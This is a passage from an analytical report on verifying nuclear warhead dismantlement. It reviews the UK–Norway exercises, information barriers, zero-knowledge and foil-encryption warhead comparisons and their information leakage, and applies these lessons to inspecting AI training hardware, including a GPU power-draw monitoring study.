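*Verifying Warhead Dismantlement*, by Cliff, Elbahtimy and Persbo, describes the exercises. They wrote it for VERTIC, a British nonprofit that took part as an independent observer. In December 2008 the inspectors toured the site and negotiated what they could do when they returned. One of their requests shows how hard it can be to tell verification from spying. They asked to measure the bomb's radiation before it was put in its container, arguing that this would be stronger evidence than a reading taken from the closed container. Torland suspected a ploy and refused. The inspectors later admitted that they had partly wanted more time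 to look at the bomb's shape and casing.

Torland agreed to many other requests only "in principle", which left it free to change its mind. As Norway and the United Kingdom point out, facts that are harmless one at a time can become sensitive when inspectors combine them, so a host may have good reason to see every request before it finally approves any. A leakage budget would serve the same purpose, but Torland had no figure for how much each request would leak or for the total leakage it could accept.

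The inspectors returned in June 2009 to follow the Odin bomb through several days of dismantlement. They had sent short CVs ahead for a pretend background check, and the hosts checked their identity each time they entered the high-security area. They handed over phones and watches, pretended to change into clothing that Torland provided, and went through a metal-detector search. Torland would have canceled the visit if any inspector had kept a forbidden item.

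Inside, escorts kept the inspectors to agreed areas and tasks, and covers hid sensitive objects. Torland supplied all the measuring equipment, the pens and the numbered notepads. Its staff collected the notepads at the exit and read them before releasing any notes. The inspectors never watched the dismantlement. They swept the rooms for radioactive material, sealed them, checked what went in and out, and measured the containers after each stage. They analyzed their results in a separate low-security building, where they could use their own equipment.

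Rules like these cannot control what inspectors remember, and Torland also failed to enforce some of them. At times the inspectors outnumbered the hosts' staff, and some took measurements with nobody watching. Under the agreement, Torland's staff were supposed to operate the instruments, but because of a misunderstanding the inspectors took all the measurements. Cliff and colleagues conclude that Torland lost control over a major part of the process.

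Despite the lapses, the inspectors reported high confidence that the declared objects had passed through the whole dismantlement process, and Torland said it was satisfied that the visit had not compromised its national security. The lapses give reason to doubt Torland's conclusion. It had supplied the instruments, which reduced the danger, but it could not know what the inspectors had measured or noticed while they were alone.

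None of the inspectors' methods could show that the object they followed was a real Odin bomb in the first place, a difficulty known as the initialization problem. A cheating host could have dismantled a convincing fake under full supervision and kept the real bomb somewhere else. Torland provided partly redacted documents about the bomb's history, but a host can easily forge documents.

### A stricter host

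In the third exercise, in December 2010, the UK played Torland and Norwegian experts played the inspectors. They met in a low-security building, unconnected with dismantlement, at a site of the Atomic Weapons Establishment, which builds and maintains Britain's warheads. The planners told the hosts to put security first and to respond to requests instead of offering help.

The UK-Norway Initiative's *The United Kingdom*, a report on this exercise, describes a much less friendly encounter. On the first day, the inspectors asked for building plans, details of how the weapons would travel, and permission to confirm the site's location by GPS. Torland refused all three. It would not say how the weapon's container was built, and it worried that even a measurement of background radiation might reveal what went on in the building.

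On the second day, Torland admitted four inspectors at a time for at most 75 minutes. It cited explosives and radiation safety, but it also wanted short visits by small groups because they were easier to control. Changing into protective clothing took up much of the time because the hosts, unlike the inspectors, had counted the changing area as part of the facility. Inside, the inspectors had to stay on marked walkways, and only one of them could approach the container to check its seals. Torland kept their notepads and gave them photocopies of the pages its security staff had cleared.

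The Norwegians completed their tasks but had little confidence in the results. They could not tell how someone might smuggle material out of the building, or how the work there fitted into the rest of the dismantlement. This resembles the trade-off in Coe and Vaynman's model, in which a host that reveals less provides weaker proof of compliance. Torland presumably gave away less in 2010 than in 2009, but neither exercise measured how much it gave away.

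Drawing on Torland's refusals, Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) suggests that a host should ask why each fact is classified. A host can disclose some details of a building's physical security and then change its security arrangements to compensate, but it cannot do the same with a warhead design. AI companies also have both kinds of secret. A company can replace an encryption key after an inspection but cannot easily replace the architecture of a finished model.

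### Inside the information barrier

A detector placed next to a warhead can reveal more than whether it contains plutonium. In 1989, as Cliff and colleagues recount, American scientists recorded the gamma rays from a warhead on a Soviet cruiser for about 20 minutes. The reading confirmed that the warhead contained plutonium and highly enriched uranium, and showed that the uranium had come from used reactor fuel. Most analysts believe that it revealed nothing sensitive about the design. But Thomas Cochran, who led the American team, suggested that the scientists took only one reading because several readings from different distances might have revealed sensitive design information.

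The UK–Norway barrier takes a reading of this kind without showing it to anyone. Each radioactive isotope gives off gamma rays at characteristic energies. A germanium detector next to the closed container measures the energy of each gamma ray that reaches it and passes the signals to an electronic unit, which counts the rays at each energy to produce a spectrum. The unit's software checks the spectrum for the energies that identify plutonium and estimates the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240. A green light comes on if the ratio is above a threshold that both sides have agreed, and a red light comes on if it isn't. The unit then deletes the measurements.

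The isotope ratio matters because weapons designers prefer plutonium with little plutonium-240. Suppose the threshold is ten parts plutonium-239 to one part plutonium-240. Plutonium that is 94% plutonium-239 and 6% plutonium-240 has a ratio of about 16 to one and passes, while a mixture of 80% and 20% has a ratio of four to one and fails. A green light shows the inspector that the plutonium is weapons-grade without revealing the exact ratio, which the host may regard as secret.

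The version of the information barrier that the inspectors used in June 2009 checked only for cobalt-60, and it gave a green light all four times. The engineers later added the plutonium test and tried it in 2012 at Dounreay, a nuclear site in Scotland, on plutonium samples of hundreds of grams with a range of isotope ratios. They improved the calculations and tested the barrier again in 2014 on internationally recognized reference samples.

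Each red or green light reveals at most one bit, by the counting bound, as long as inspectors can observe nothing else. But if they could reset the threshold each time, ten runs of a perfectly accurate barrier would locate the ratio to within about a thousandth of its possible range. Even with a fixed threshold, repeated runs could reveal how close a sample is to it. The number of gamma rays varies randomly, so a sample just above the threshold will sometimes fail by chance, and an inspector could estimate its distance from the threshold from the share of red lights. The agreement therefore has to fix the threshold and limit the number of runs.

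### Earlier barriers

The UK and Norway took many of their ideas from the Trilateral Initiative, in which the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) worked on similar problems from 1996 to 2002. Its aim was to let the agency monitor plutonium from dismantled weapons. The experts reviewed every available way of measuring plutonium and concluded that all of them could reveal weapon secrets if inspectors saw the raw data. They therefore designed a barrier that checked for three properties:

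- The item contains plutonium.
- It has at most one part plutonium-240 to ten parts plutonium-239.
- Its mass is above a minimum agreed for each facility.

The team built and demonstrated a prototype. In 2002 Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, told its members the experts had agreed that the technology could verify any form of such material without disclosing sensitive information. Outsiders could not check this, because the technical documents were still confidential when Cliff and colleagues wrote in 2010. The project had ended long before then, after new governments in Washington and Moscow lost interest.

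Both barriers test *attributes*, properties that many warheads share. The alternative is to compare an item with a *template*, a stored measurement of a warhead that both sides accept as genuine. Two American systems took this approach. CIVET, from Brookhaven National Laboratory, used a high-resolution germanium detector and a computer without permanent memory, so that no measurements would remain after the power went off. TRIS, from Sandia National Laboratories, used a sodium iodide detector, which records less detail.

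A template can show that an item matches a particular type of warhead. An attribute test, such as one for weapons-grade plutonium, is less specific, because many objects that are not warheads could pass it. But the template is secret and someone has to protect it between inspections, whereas an attribute test needs to store only the threshold, which both sides already know. Physicists have since proposed zero-knowledge comparisons of warheads, which avoid recording any secret measurement.

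### A device that both sides can trust

The host must be sure that the barrier leaks nothing, which is established by *certification*, and the inspector must be sure that its results are accurate, which is established by *authentication*. These needs conflict because each side would feel safest with a barrier it controlled. The host would prefer to build the barrier and never let it leave the site, but it might then show a green light whatever is in the container. The inspector would prefer to bring one and take it home afterward, but it might secretly store the spectrum.

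The UK and Norway therefore designed their barrier together, and each built a prototype. The UK-Norway Initiative's *Presentation on the UK–Norway Initiative on Nuclear Warhead Dismantlement Verification* (2009) assumes that the parties will trust only a barrier they developed jointly. It also expects complex equipment to be hard to authenticate, and warns that even a successful authentication may not convince decision-makers who lack technical training. The engineers chose simple parts that anyone can buy and kept the computing to a minimum.

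They also wrote the software in two programming languages to find out which version would be easier to authenticate. One version is in Ada, which is fairly easy to read, but a separate program has to translate it for the processor, and someone could tamper with the translation. The other is in assembly code, which is harder to read but corresponds closely to the instructions the processor carries out.

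Even if the design is good, the host could have tampered with a particular copy. The Trilateral Initiative preferred to have the host make several copies, some for the inspector to take away and examine and the rest to stay under seal until needed. The copies that leave cannot contain a warhead's secrets because they have never been near one. Suppose the host makes ten copies and rigs one. If the inspector picks one at random for use and takes the other nine apart, the rigged copy has a one-in-ten chance of being used. Otherwise it is among the nine she takes apart, and she will catch the host if the tampering is visible.

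Before a measurement with the UK–Norway information barrier, the inspector can ask the host to swap out any module and can then examine the one removed. After a measurement, she could still examine every module except the data processor, which has handled the secret spectrum.

These checks work only if nobody can switch the equipment between selection and use. The 2010 exercise tested this with seals, which are much simpler than a barrier. The inspectors picked two sets at random, took one away to analyze and left the other for the container. The second set traveled in a clear plastic bag so that everyone could watch it, but both sides still lost sight of it at times.

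The most serious gap is at the detector, which was initially outside the project. The detector receives the full spectrum before the barrier removes anything, and Cliff and colleagues warn that someone could copy or alter the data on the way to the electronic unit. Limiting the display to one bit does not prevent someone from secretly copying the data before it reaches that unit. The June 2009 exercise did not test for such copying, because the players only pretended to certify and authenticate the equipment.

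The plutonium trials mainly addressed the inspector's worry about accuracy. The engineers used them to estimate how often the barrier would wrongly pass or fail a sample in a laboratory, though the 2015 paper gives no error rates. It also describes no attempt to recover hidden measurements from the device, which is what the host would most want to see. The team later published the design and software for others to study. *Investigating the method of UK* (Reistad, Syed and colleagues, 2019) examined how robust and sensitive the barrier's algorithm is, which also concerns accuracy. Norway and the United Kingdom call the barrier a research tool and expect it would be challenging to use in a real inspection.

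### What anyone measured

The published reports on the UK–Norway exercises do not quantify what the inspectors learned. The hosts judged their protection by whether they had suitable procedures and whether they felt satisfied afterward. The 2010 paper acknowledges that a host cannot always give explicit reasons for its judgments about national security. It calls for a metric of the two sides' confidence and trust, but this would not measure how much was revealed, because an inspector can be very confident that a host has complied and still have learned too much.

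From 2013, the project ran exercises with King's College London in which students role-played the inspections. Researchers used questionnaires, interviews and focus groups to track how the students' confidence and trust changed. This method could help show when inspectors become convinced, but it does not measure how much information leaks.

No one in the 2010 exercise was assigned to steal secrets either. The inspectors were told to understand the building and the containers, plan future monitoring, keep their team safe and respect the NPT. The Odin was a fictional bomb, which made it well suited to a test of leakage. The planners could have made up a list of secrets about it, hidden them around the site and questioned the inspectors afterward, but the reports mention no such list.

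Other studies also relied on verbal ratings. In 1997 a US Department of Energy study compared four ways of monitoring dismantlement and rated each one's risk of accidentally losing classified information from low to high. After a practice inspection at its own warhead assembly area in 2002, the UK reported "considerable operational impact and security implications". A host cannot work out from either description how many secrets it would lose or which ones.

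A much older American test did count. In Field Test 34, in 1967, 26 American inspectors, nearly all of them serving officers, stood in for Soviet ones at four US nuclear plants. They examined 72 objects, of which 40 were real nuclear weapons and 32 were fakes. The testers made no effort to hide classified information. They wanted to know how much each level of access would expose, and how well it would help inspectors to tell real weapons from fakes. Cliff and colleagues reproduce the results:

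| What inspectors could do with the weapons | Classified items exposed by inspecting the weapons | Classified items exposed in the whole test | Correct calls, real or fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examine the outside, weigh and measure | 2 | 34 | 48% |
| Also look through open access doors and use Geiger counters | 4 | 41 | 68% |
| Also take photographs and use neutron and gamma-ray instruments | 6 | 60 | 75% |
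| Also study X-ray images | 58 | 112 | 80% |

Inspections with open doors and Geiger counters exposed two more classified items than an external examination did, and they raised the share of correct judgements by 20 percentage points. Adding X-ray images exposed another 52 items and raised the share by only 5 more points. A host with these figures could reasonably allow the Geiger counters and refuse the X-rays. The published results of the UK–Norway exercises would not support such a precise choice.

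Like a count of bits, this count ignores how much harm each disclosure would do. It also leaves out unclassified facts that would still have helped a foreign government. The inspectors recorded only 56% of the items they were exposed to, which the test's final report attributed to their limited training and experience. They noticed more as the test went on. A host that expects expert inspectors should therefore plan around the number of items exposed, not the number these inspectors recorded.

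The final report also warned that inspectors could pick up tiny samples of material without their escorts noticing. It recommended that the United States admit no foreign inspectors until American inspectors had thoroughly tested the procedures in the field, mainly to make sure classified information would be safe.

### Criticism of the program

The UK and Norway invited criticism from delegates of 12 non-nuclear states and the United States at a workshop in London in December 2011. *The UK*, the UK-Norway Initiative's report on the workshop, records that delegates found the scenario realistic but thought that real inspections might be more hostile. They also noted that people from other cultures might have produced different results, and that the Norwegians' excellent English had helped. The 2010 exercise partly addresses the concern about hostility, since its planners had made the host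 uncooperative. But in the exercises of 2008 and 2009, unlike in Field Test 34, the hosts never tried to cheat.

A harsher criticism is that the program was more useful for diplomacy than for verification. Plant (2019), in *The Disarmament Laboratory*, points out that Britain cut its arsenal without any verification. He argues that verification research helped the Labour government of the time reassure party members who disliked nuclear weapons. He also finds the first three years of work with Norway technically slight compared with Britain's work with the United States, which in the same period included measurements on classified American objects and exercises at working weapons plants.

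Plant himself offers much of the defense of the program as diplomacy. Britain and Norway could not share nuclear secrets, as Britain and the United States can under a 1958 agreement, and at first neither knew how the other worked. Norwegian participants said the 2010 exercise was a turning point because it convinced them that British security concerns were genuine. Plant also counts it as a success that cooperation between nuclear-armed and non-nuclear states on verification now seems unremarkable. This defense is fair, but it does not make up for the missing measurements. *Disarmament Verification*, a presentation by Reistad, one of the Norwegian scientists involved, still described the field as "scientifically unexplored".

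Governments may have better figures than they have published. In 2011, Britain and the United States rehearsed the dismantlement of a mock warhead that contained real fissile material. According to Plant, British research in 2016 included some assessment of how different inspection regimes would affect security and proliferation risks at UK sites. In 2017, Britain, Norway, Sweden and the United States held a larger and more realistic exercise at a former nuclear weapons base in England. When Plant wrote in 2019, the four countries had given only general briefings on it.

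## Warhead comparisons designed to reveal nothing

The UK–Norway information barrier records secret data about a warhead and then has to keep it from the inspector. *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2014), by researchers at Princeton and Microsoft, proposes a test that never records the secret data. The inspector would confirm that two warheads match from a result she could have predicted before the test began. Two years later, a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) published a method that lets the inspector see real measurements but scrambles them with a secret piece of metal.

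Both methods are template comparisons, which check a warhead against a genuine one called the *reference warhead*. *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, an early paper on the Princeton idea by Glaser, Barak and Goldston, explains that in an attribute test, a host that knows the thresholds also knows exactly which kinds of cheating will go unnoticed. A comparison leaves less room for cheating, but it has to examine the warhead in far more detail, so a leak could reveal far more.

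### How the Princeton comparison works

The test fires fast neutrons through a closed container holding a warhead and into an array of detectors. Some parts of the warhead stop more neutrons than others, so the detectors would normally produce a radiograph, much like a medical X-ray, that showed the design. Each detector is a glass tube of gel filled with liquid droplets. A fast neutron can turn a droplet into a visible bubble, which stays in the gel until someone counts it. The detectors contain no electronics that the host could tamper with or the inspector could use to spy.

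Because the bubbles stay, a detector adds up the neutrons from several exposures, and the host can use an earlier exposure to hide the radiograph. Glaser, Barak and Goldston, in *Toward a Secure Inspection System for Nuclear Warhead Verification Without Information Barrier*, set out the steps in 2013:

1. The two sides agree on a reference warhead and on a total, N_max, which is the number of bubbles a detector would collect with nothing in the way.
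2. The inspector announces which orientations of the container and which detector positions she wants to measure.
3. The host works out how many bubbles the reference warhead would produce at each position, N_exp. In private, it exposes two detectors for that position until each holds the complement, N_pre = N_max − N_exp. Opaque covers hide these preloads.
4. The inspector decides at random which detector of each pair goes behind the reference warhead and which goes behind the warhead under test.
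5. Both warheads receive the same dose of neutrons, and the two sides count the bubbles.

Suppose N_max is 1,000, as in the 2013 simulations, and consider two positions, one behind a thick part of the warhead and one behind a thin part. The other numbers in this example are invented.

| | Behind the thick part | Behind the thin part |
|---|---|---|
| Bubbles the reference warhead adds | 300 | 700 |
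| Preload | 700 | 300 |
| Average total for a matching warhead | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Average total for a fake that adds 450 and 700 | 1,150 | 1,000 |

With a matching warhead, both positions end at about 1,000 bubbles, and the inspector cannot tell which one was behind the thick part. The fake lets too many neutrons through at one position, and the inspector can detect it from the 150 extra bubbles there.

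A cheating host might prepare one detector with a preload of 550 to suit the fake. But the inspector chooses where each detector goes, so half the time she will put that one behind the reference warhead. The totals will then be about 850 and 1,150, and she will catch the host. After five rounds, the chance of catching the host is about 97%. Testing more warheads together takes fewer rounds. In *Designing Protocols for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, Philippe, Barak and Glaser consider testing 25 warheads together with a reference. If one of the 25 is fake, the inspector has a 96% chance of exposing it in a single round, because only one of the 26 preloads suits it.

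### Why the scatter reveals nothing

Neutrons arrive at random, so the totals vary around 1,000 even for a perfect match. These counts follow the Poisson distribution, in which the variance (the square of the standard deviation) equals the average. Behind the thick part, the preload contributes a variance of 700 and the warhead 300, and behind the thin part these figures are swapped. The total variance is 1,000 in both places, which gives a standard deviation of about 32. An inspector could produce statistically identical numbers without measuring a warhead, by drawing random values from a Poisson distribution with an average of 1,000.

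This works only if the preload is random. If the host put exactly 700 bubbles in one detector and 300 in the other, both would still average 1,000, but the standard deviation would be about 17 behind the thick part and 26 behind the thin part. After enough matching tests, an inspector could work out the secret from the scatter alone.

For a true match, the probability of each possible total doesn't depend on the warhead's design. Maximal leakage is then exactly zero, because the highest probabilities of the possible results across all designs add up to 1, and the logarithm of 1 is 0. Philippe and colleagues use the same condition to define *perfect* zero knowledge, and they define a weaker *statistical* version in which the probabilities may differ, but by too little for anyone to detect. Real warheads would need the weaker version, because two objects built from the same blueprint are never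 quite identical.

The proof covers only the final bubble counts. If old bubbles looked different from new ones, the inspector could count the preload separately, so the 2013 paper requires that preloaded bubbles show no detectable aging. Neutrons can also make the detectors slightly radioactive, and the Princeton group's later protocol assumes that the inspector cannot measure this.

### The laboratory test

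In *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016) tested the method on 2-inch cubes of steel and aluminum under an aluminum hood. They placed seven preloaded detectors behind the cubes and used one orientation and one neutron energy. Each arrangement had ten exposures of about four minutes, which together gave an N_max of 1,191 bubbles. They then calculated how much the seven totals differed from N_max, using a statistic that should be around 7 for a match.

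| Arrangement under the hood | Test statistic | Chance of a result this extreme from a match |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the reference | 6.6 | 47% |
| Mirror image of the reference | 453 | less than 1 in 10^16 |
| One steel cube added | 133 | less than 1 in 10^16 |
| One steel cube removed | 88 | 3 in 10^16 |
| One steel cube replaced with aluminum | 18 | 1.3% |

The test easily caught the three larger changes, but whether it caught the aluminum cube depends on the threshold. A rule that rejects results an honest match would produce less than 1% of the time would let the substitution pass. A 5% rule would reject it, but would also reject one honest match in twenty. The team suggests a tighter criterion or repeated tests for changes this small.

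The first row is the important one for leakage. The scatter of the matching arrangement agreed with the prediction, which is consistent with the inspector learning nothing. This is encouraging, but the check covers only seven totals from one object, and the paper describes no attempt to reconstruct the arrangement from the counts. Random error at each detector was roughly 50 to 60 bubbles, or about 5% of the total, and could hide a smaller systematic error. The team reports one such error, of less than 2%, from a shortcut in preparing the preloads.

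The host also has to measure the reference object before it can calculate the preloads, and any random error in that measurement carries over into all of them. These errors tend to be larger where more neutrons get through, so they contain some information about the design. Philippe and colleagues acknowledge that this could leak information when an inspector tests many matching items. The host can make the error as small as it likes by taking more radiographs beforehand, but the paper does not say how many would be enough for a given number of inspections.

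### A secret foil

The MIT method, which Kemp, Danagoulian and colleagues (2016) proposed in *Physical cryptographic verification of nuclear warheads*, relies on nuclear resonance fluorescence, in which each isotope absorbs high-energy photons at a few precise energies and then emits photons again. The host sends a beam with a wide range of energies through the warhead. The more uranium-235 the warhead contains, for example, the weaker the beam becomes at the energies that uranium-235 absorbs. The weakened beam then strikes a foil containing the same isotopes, and the foil emits photons at those energies. Lead shields the detectors from the warhead, so the detectors record mainly the foil's emission.

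For a flat slab of a single isotope, the brightness of one emission line is roughly

brightness = A · e^(−μD) · (1 − e^(−νX))

where D is the thickness of the isotope in the warhead and X its thickness in the foil. The constants μ and ν describe how strongly the isotope absorbs photons, and A covers the beam and the detectors. Only the host knows X. A thick warhead with a thick foil can give the same brightness as a thin warhead with a thin foil, so a single line does not reveal D. But if the foil stays the same while the host swaps one warhead for another, identical warheads will give the same brightness.

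In *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence*, Vavrek, Henderson and Danagoulian (2017) tested the technique on plates of depleted uranium between layers of plastic. They made fakes by replacing some or all of the uranium with lead of almost the same mass per unit area. A fake with all its uranium replaced differed from its reference by 7.9 standard deviations in one measurement and 9.8 in another. A thicker all-lead fake differed by 10.7, and one with half its uranium replaced differed by 4.6. A genuine object measured again the next day differed by 1.7, mainly because the beam had changed. An alarm threshold of 3 standard deviations would have caught every fake and passed the genuine object, but a threshold of 5 would have missed the half-lead fake.

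The measurements took about an hour per object. Vavrek and colleagues estimate that a purpose-built facility costing about $5 million could test one orientation of a realistic warhead in 15 minutes to 5 hours, depending on the design. They also point out an advantage over the Princeton method, which uses fast neutrons. These distinguish isotopes poorly, so a well-chosen substitute material might pass undetected in a plain neutron radiograph. The Princeton group has proposed using several neutron energies to address this weakness.

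### What an inspector could infer from the foil

According to the abstract of the 2016 paper, the MIT method reveals neither the structure nor the composition of the warhead. But Vavrek and colleagues write that the method is not zero-knowledge, because the inspector sees the scrambled measurements and not just a pass or fail, and that how much it protects is uncertain.

Their main worry is that most isotopes have several emission lines. Each line has its own absorption constants, but D and X are the same for all of them. Two lines can therefore give two equations with two unknowns, which an inspector may be able to solve. The real equations contain other unknowns, but Vavrek and colleagues accept that an inspector who makes some simplifying approximations may have enough lines to work out the warhead's thickness.

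They recommend adding *encryption plates*, which are extra layers of warhead material in the beam whose thickness only the host knows. An inspector who solves the equations learns only the combined thickness of the warhead and the plates. This is an upper limit on the warhead's thickness, so it can still reveal something. Suppose the warhead's layer could be any whole number of millimeters from 1 to 10, and the host picks plates at random from 0 to 9 millimeters. The inspector learns nothing from a combined thickness of 10 millimeters, but a combined thickness of 1 millimeter means the warhead's layer must be 1 millimeter thick. The maximal leakage is 0.93 bits, compared with 3.3 bits without the plates. If the host chose new plates for each inspection, the smallest combined thickness measured so far would get closer to the warhead's true thickness as inspections continued.

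Vavrek and colleagues left the plates out of their experiment to keep the beam as strong as possible. The experiment therefore tested how well the method detects fakes, but not how well the full set of protections keeps the secret. The photons between the emission lines might also carry information. In the 1–2 MeV range, their number differed by 5% between the thicker uranium object and its all-lead fake, and by 2% in the other comparisons made on a single day. Vavrek and colleagues think this background reveals little about the warhead, but call a thorough analysis a vital next step. They also describe a recording device, then in development, that would discard everything except one line per isotope.

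*A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (Engel and Danagoulian, 2019) later showed that a related method, which also relies on physical encryption, is feasible with neutrons instead of photons.

### What leaks when a test goes wrong

On 3 September 2014, specialists in radiation detection, cryptography and arms control met at Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, to look for weaknesses in the Princeton proposal. *Report on a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Tabletop Exercise* (Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues, 2015) records that the participants liked the inspector's last-minute choice of detectors and agreed that a perfect match would in theory reveal nothing. They objected that real tests are imperfect, and that any total other than N_max can expose part of the preload.

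An incorrect neutron dose is one way a test can reveal the secret counts, even when the warhead is genuine and the host is honest. Suppose that in the example above, the neutron source delivers only 90% of the agreed dose. The average total falls to 970 behind the thick part (700 + 270) and to 930 behind the thin part (300 + 630). The shortfalls of 30 and 70 are a tenth of the secret counts, 300 and 700. If the source fails to switch on, the inspector finds 700 and 300 bubbles and can subtract them from 1,000 to get the secret counts.

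Misalignment has a similar effect. If the warhead sits slightly to one side of where the host assumed, there will be too many bubbles on one side of each internal edge and too few on the other, so the totals will show the outlines of the parts.

Errors too small to notice in one test can add up over many. Suppose a small misalignment adds 10 bubbles to a detector's average if there is an edge in front of it, and none if there isn't. The standard deviation of a single total is 32, so one test reveals very little about whether there is an edge. After 100 tests with the same misalignment, the standard deviation of the average is only 3.2, and 10 extra bubbles stand out clearly. The maximal leakage about this one edge grows from 0.17 bits after one test to 0.92 bits after 100, even though every one of those tests could have passed.

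Marleau and colleagues also asked how an inspector can know that the equipment would reject a fake. The inspector could test an object that should fail, but the result would reveal secret information about the host's warhead. If the inspector brings a block known to add 400 bubbles at some position and the total is 1,100, the preload must have been 700 and the warhead's own count must be 300. The slides for a later talk, *Zero Knowledge Protocol*, by Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues (2015), state that any negative result is an information leak.

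At a 5% threshold, one honest match in twenty fails because of random scatter alone. These failures reveal nothing, since the totals still come from the same distribution for every design. But nobody can tell from a single failure whether it came from chance, a misaligned container or a fake. Repeating the test can settle the question, but if there is a real difference, each repetition also reveals more about it.

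Raising N_max makes the test more sensitive, so a fake is easier to detect, but the host's own mistakes are also easier to see. The simulations for the 2014 paper used an N_max of 5,000, according to slides by Glaser (2015). At that setting, a 1% deviation is 50 bubbles against a standard deviation of 71, while at 1,000 it is 10 bubbles against 32. *Zero Knowledge Protocol*, the follow-up paper from Sandia by Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues, lists this trade-off between leakage and confidence as one way a real measurement differs from the cryptographic idea.

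The panel showed that an honest host can lose secrets, but it did not estimate how large any of these leaks would be, or how precisely a host must align a warhead or control the dose. One panel member had taken part in a red-team exercise organized by the Princeton researchers, in which people try to defeat a system to test it, but the Sandia report does not describe the results.

### Replies and repairs

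The Princeton researchers do not seem to have published a point-by-point reply, but their papers address several of the objections. The 2013 paper, written before the Sandia exercise, suggests that the host shuffle the detectors before the inspector counts the bubbles. The test requires only the set of totals, so she can still check whether they are consistent with N_max, but she can't tell where any deviation occurred. The Sandia panel proposed the same remedy.

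Mixing would hide the outlines that a misaligned warhead produces, but it would be less effective against a faulty dose. With 90% of the intended dose, the inspector would still find some detectors about 30 bubbles short and others about 70 short, which would show roughly how much of the warhead is thick and how much is thin. The panel also doubted whether the spread of the totals would be safe to reveal.

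Philippe, Barak and Glaser propose a further safeguard against misalignment, misplaced detectors and source faults. The host could commit to the results before the inspector sees them, so that it has time to look for mistakes but can't change the numbers. This protects the host only if it may refuse to show a bad result. The Sandia panel warned that a right to withhold results would weaken the inspector's random choice. A host with a fake would get a bad pairing half the time and could blame a misalignment each time. The two sides could agree to cap withheld results slightly above the rate at which honest tests go wrong, but they would have to measure that rate first.

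Under the 2016 protocol, the inspector can check the equipment without a fake object by picking some of the used detectors for a retest. The host squeezes the bubbles in them back into droplets and exposes the detectors to the neutron source again. This shows whether they count neutrons correctly, and it reveals nothing about the warhead because the preload is gone. It does not show that the whole arrangement would have rejected a fake, so it answers only part of the objection.

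Philippe, Goldston and colleagues also argue that the risk of leakage may discourage cheating, since a host that presents a fake may expose its own secrets. This argument is reasonable for deliberate fraud, but most of the Sandia objections concern accidents, which an honest host would be right to worry about.

### Trusting the reference warhead

Even a perfect comparison shows only that two objects are the same. The Sandia panel pointed out that every item would match if every container were empty. This is the initialization problem again, so the inspector needs an independent reason to believe that the reference is a real warhead.

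The usual proposal is to let the inspector choose the reference warhead at random from missiles on active duty. A host that kept fakes on many of its missiles would weaken its own forces and risk discovery if the inspector chose several warheads and compared them with one another. If one missile in ten carried a fake, five random choices would include at least one fake 41% of the time, and twenty would do so 88% of the time. The Sandia panel recommended research on this idea. However, a mismatch between a real warhead and a fake could expose part of the real design.

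Someone has to guard the reference warhead once it has been chosen. The Sandia follow-up paper argues that it must be present at every later comparison, with an unbroken record of its custody. The Princeton researchers think that inspectors could sometimes skip measuring it, because the chance that they might measure it would deter cheating. This would save time, but the reference would still need to be available and secure.

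Testing the reference directly would bring back the problem the comparison was supposed to avoid. An attribute test would need an information barrier. The Sandia slides raise the possibility of dismantling some randomly chosen warheads to confirm they are real, which would presumably expose much more than any of the comparisons. Vavrek and colleagues call the choice of a reference an open question and say that answering it requires classified knowledge of how a country handles its weapons. Princeton University (2016) also listed the question as unresolved when it announced the cube experiment. Its other unresolved questions were how to keep the preloads both secret and trustworthy, and whether it is safe to irradiate real warheads.

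### Zero for a match, more for a mistake

For an honest match with accurate equipment, the Princeton method leaks less than a red or green light that also reveals something about the design. When something goes wrong, the Princeton method has a much higher limit on what it can leak. The light can reveal at most one bit however badly the host has aligned the warhead, provided the device behind it is sound. The 2013 simulations of the Princeton method used 367 detectors. If each one can show about a thousand totals, the counting bound is about 3,700 bits per exposure. Shuffling the detectors lowers it to about 1,100 bits. These are upper limits and not estimates, but they show that the format of the result gives the host little protection once the totals depend on the design.

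Philippe, Barak and Glaser recognize that an information barrier has a simple output but needs complicated equipment that both sides must trust, while bubble detectors are simple but produce a complicated output. They suggest that a practical system might combine the two. A comparison could also reveal less by using fewer measurements. Glaser, Barak and colleagues (2020) note in *Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification* that TRIS, the American template system, identifies warheads from only 16 numbers. At 10 bits each, these numbers could reveal at most 160 bits.

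AI inspections that rely on comparisons would face the same choice. Suppose an inspector has a host rerun an earlier training job and compares the results with those recorded at the time. If she sees only the differences and there are none, she learns only that the results match. But a rerun might differ for innocent reasons, such as a wrong software setting or rounding on a different chip, and the pattern of differences could then reveal something about the model. A device that reported only "match" or "no match" would limit each comparison to one bit, but it would also make it harder for the inspector to find out what had gone wrong.

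A host considering such a test would need to know how much it leaks when everything works and when something fails, and how often failures happen. The cube experiment provides some evidence on leakage when everything works. Neither the Princeton nor the MIT experiment quantified leakage after a fault. A trial could measure this by misaligning an object, cutting the dose short or presenting a near match, and then asking a red team to reconstruct the secret.

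## What power draw, network traffic and other side channels give away

An inspector may be able to tell whether a chip is training a model without looking at the model. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested whether the electric current drawn by a GPU, the type of chip that does most AI computation, is enough to check what its owner says it is doing. The sensor was a Rogowski coil, a loop that goes around a power cable and detects changes in the current. Kimpson put one on the supply of a single Nvidia H200 NVL, a data center GPU, and took about 200,000 readings a second. The 23.4 hours of recordings cover idling, inference and training.

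Kimpson's detector is trained only on permitted work, in this case idling and inference, whereas most detectors are trained on examples of both permitted and forbidden work. It reduces each five-second window of current to 25 numbers and raises an alarm if they don't resemble those from permitted work. The inspector therefore doesn't have to guess how a cheating host would disguise its training.

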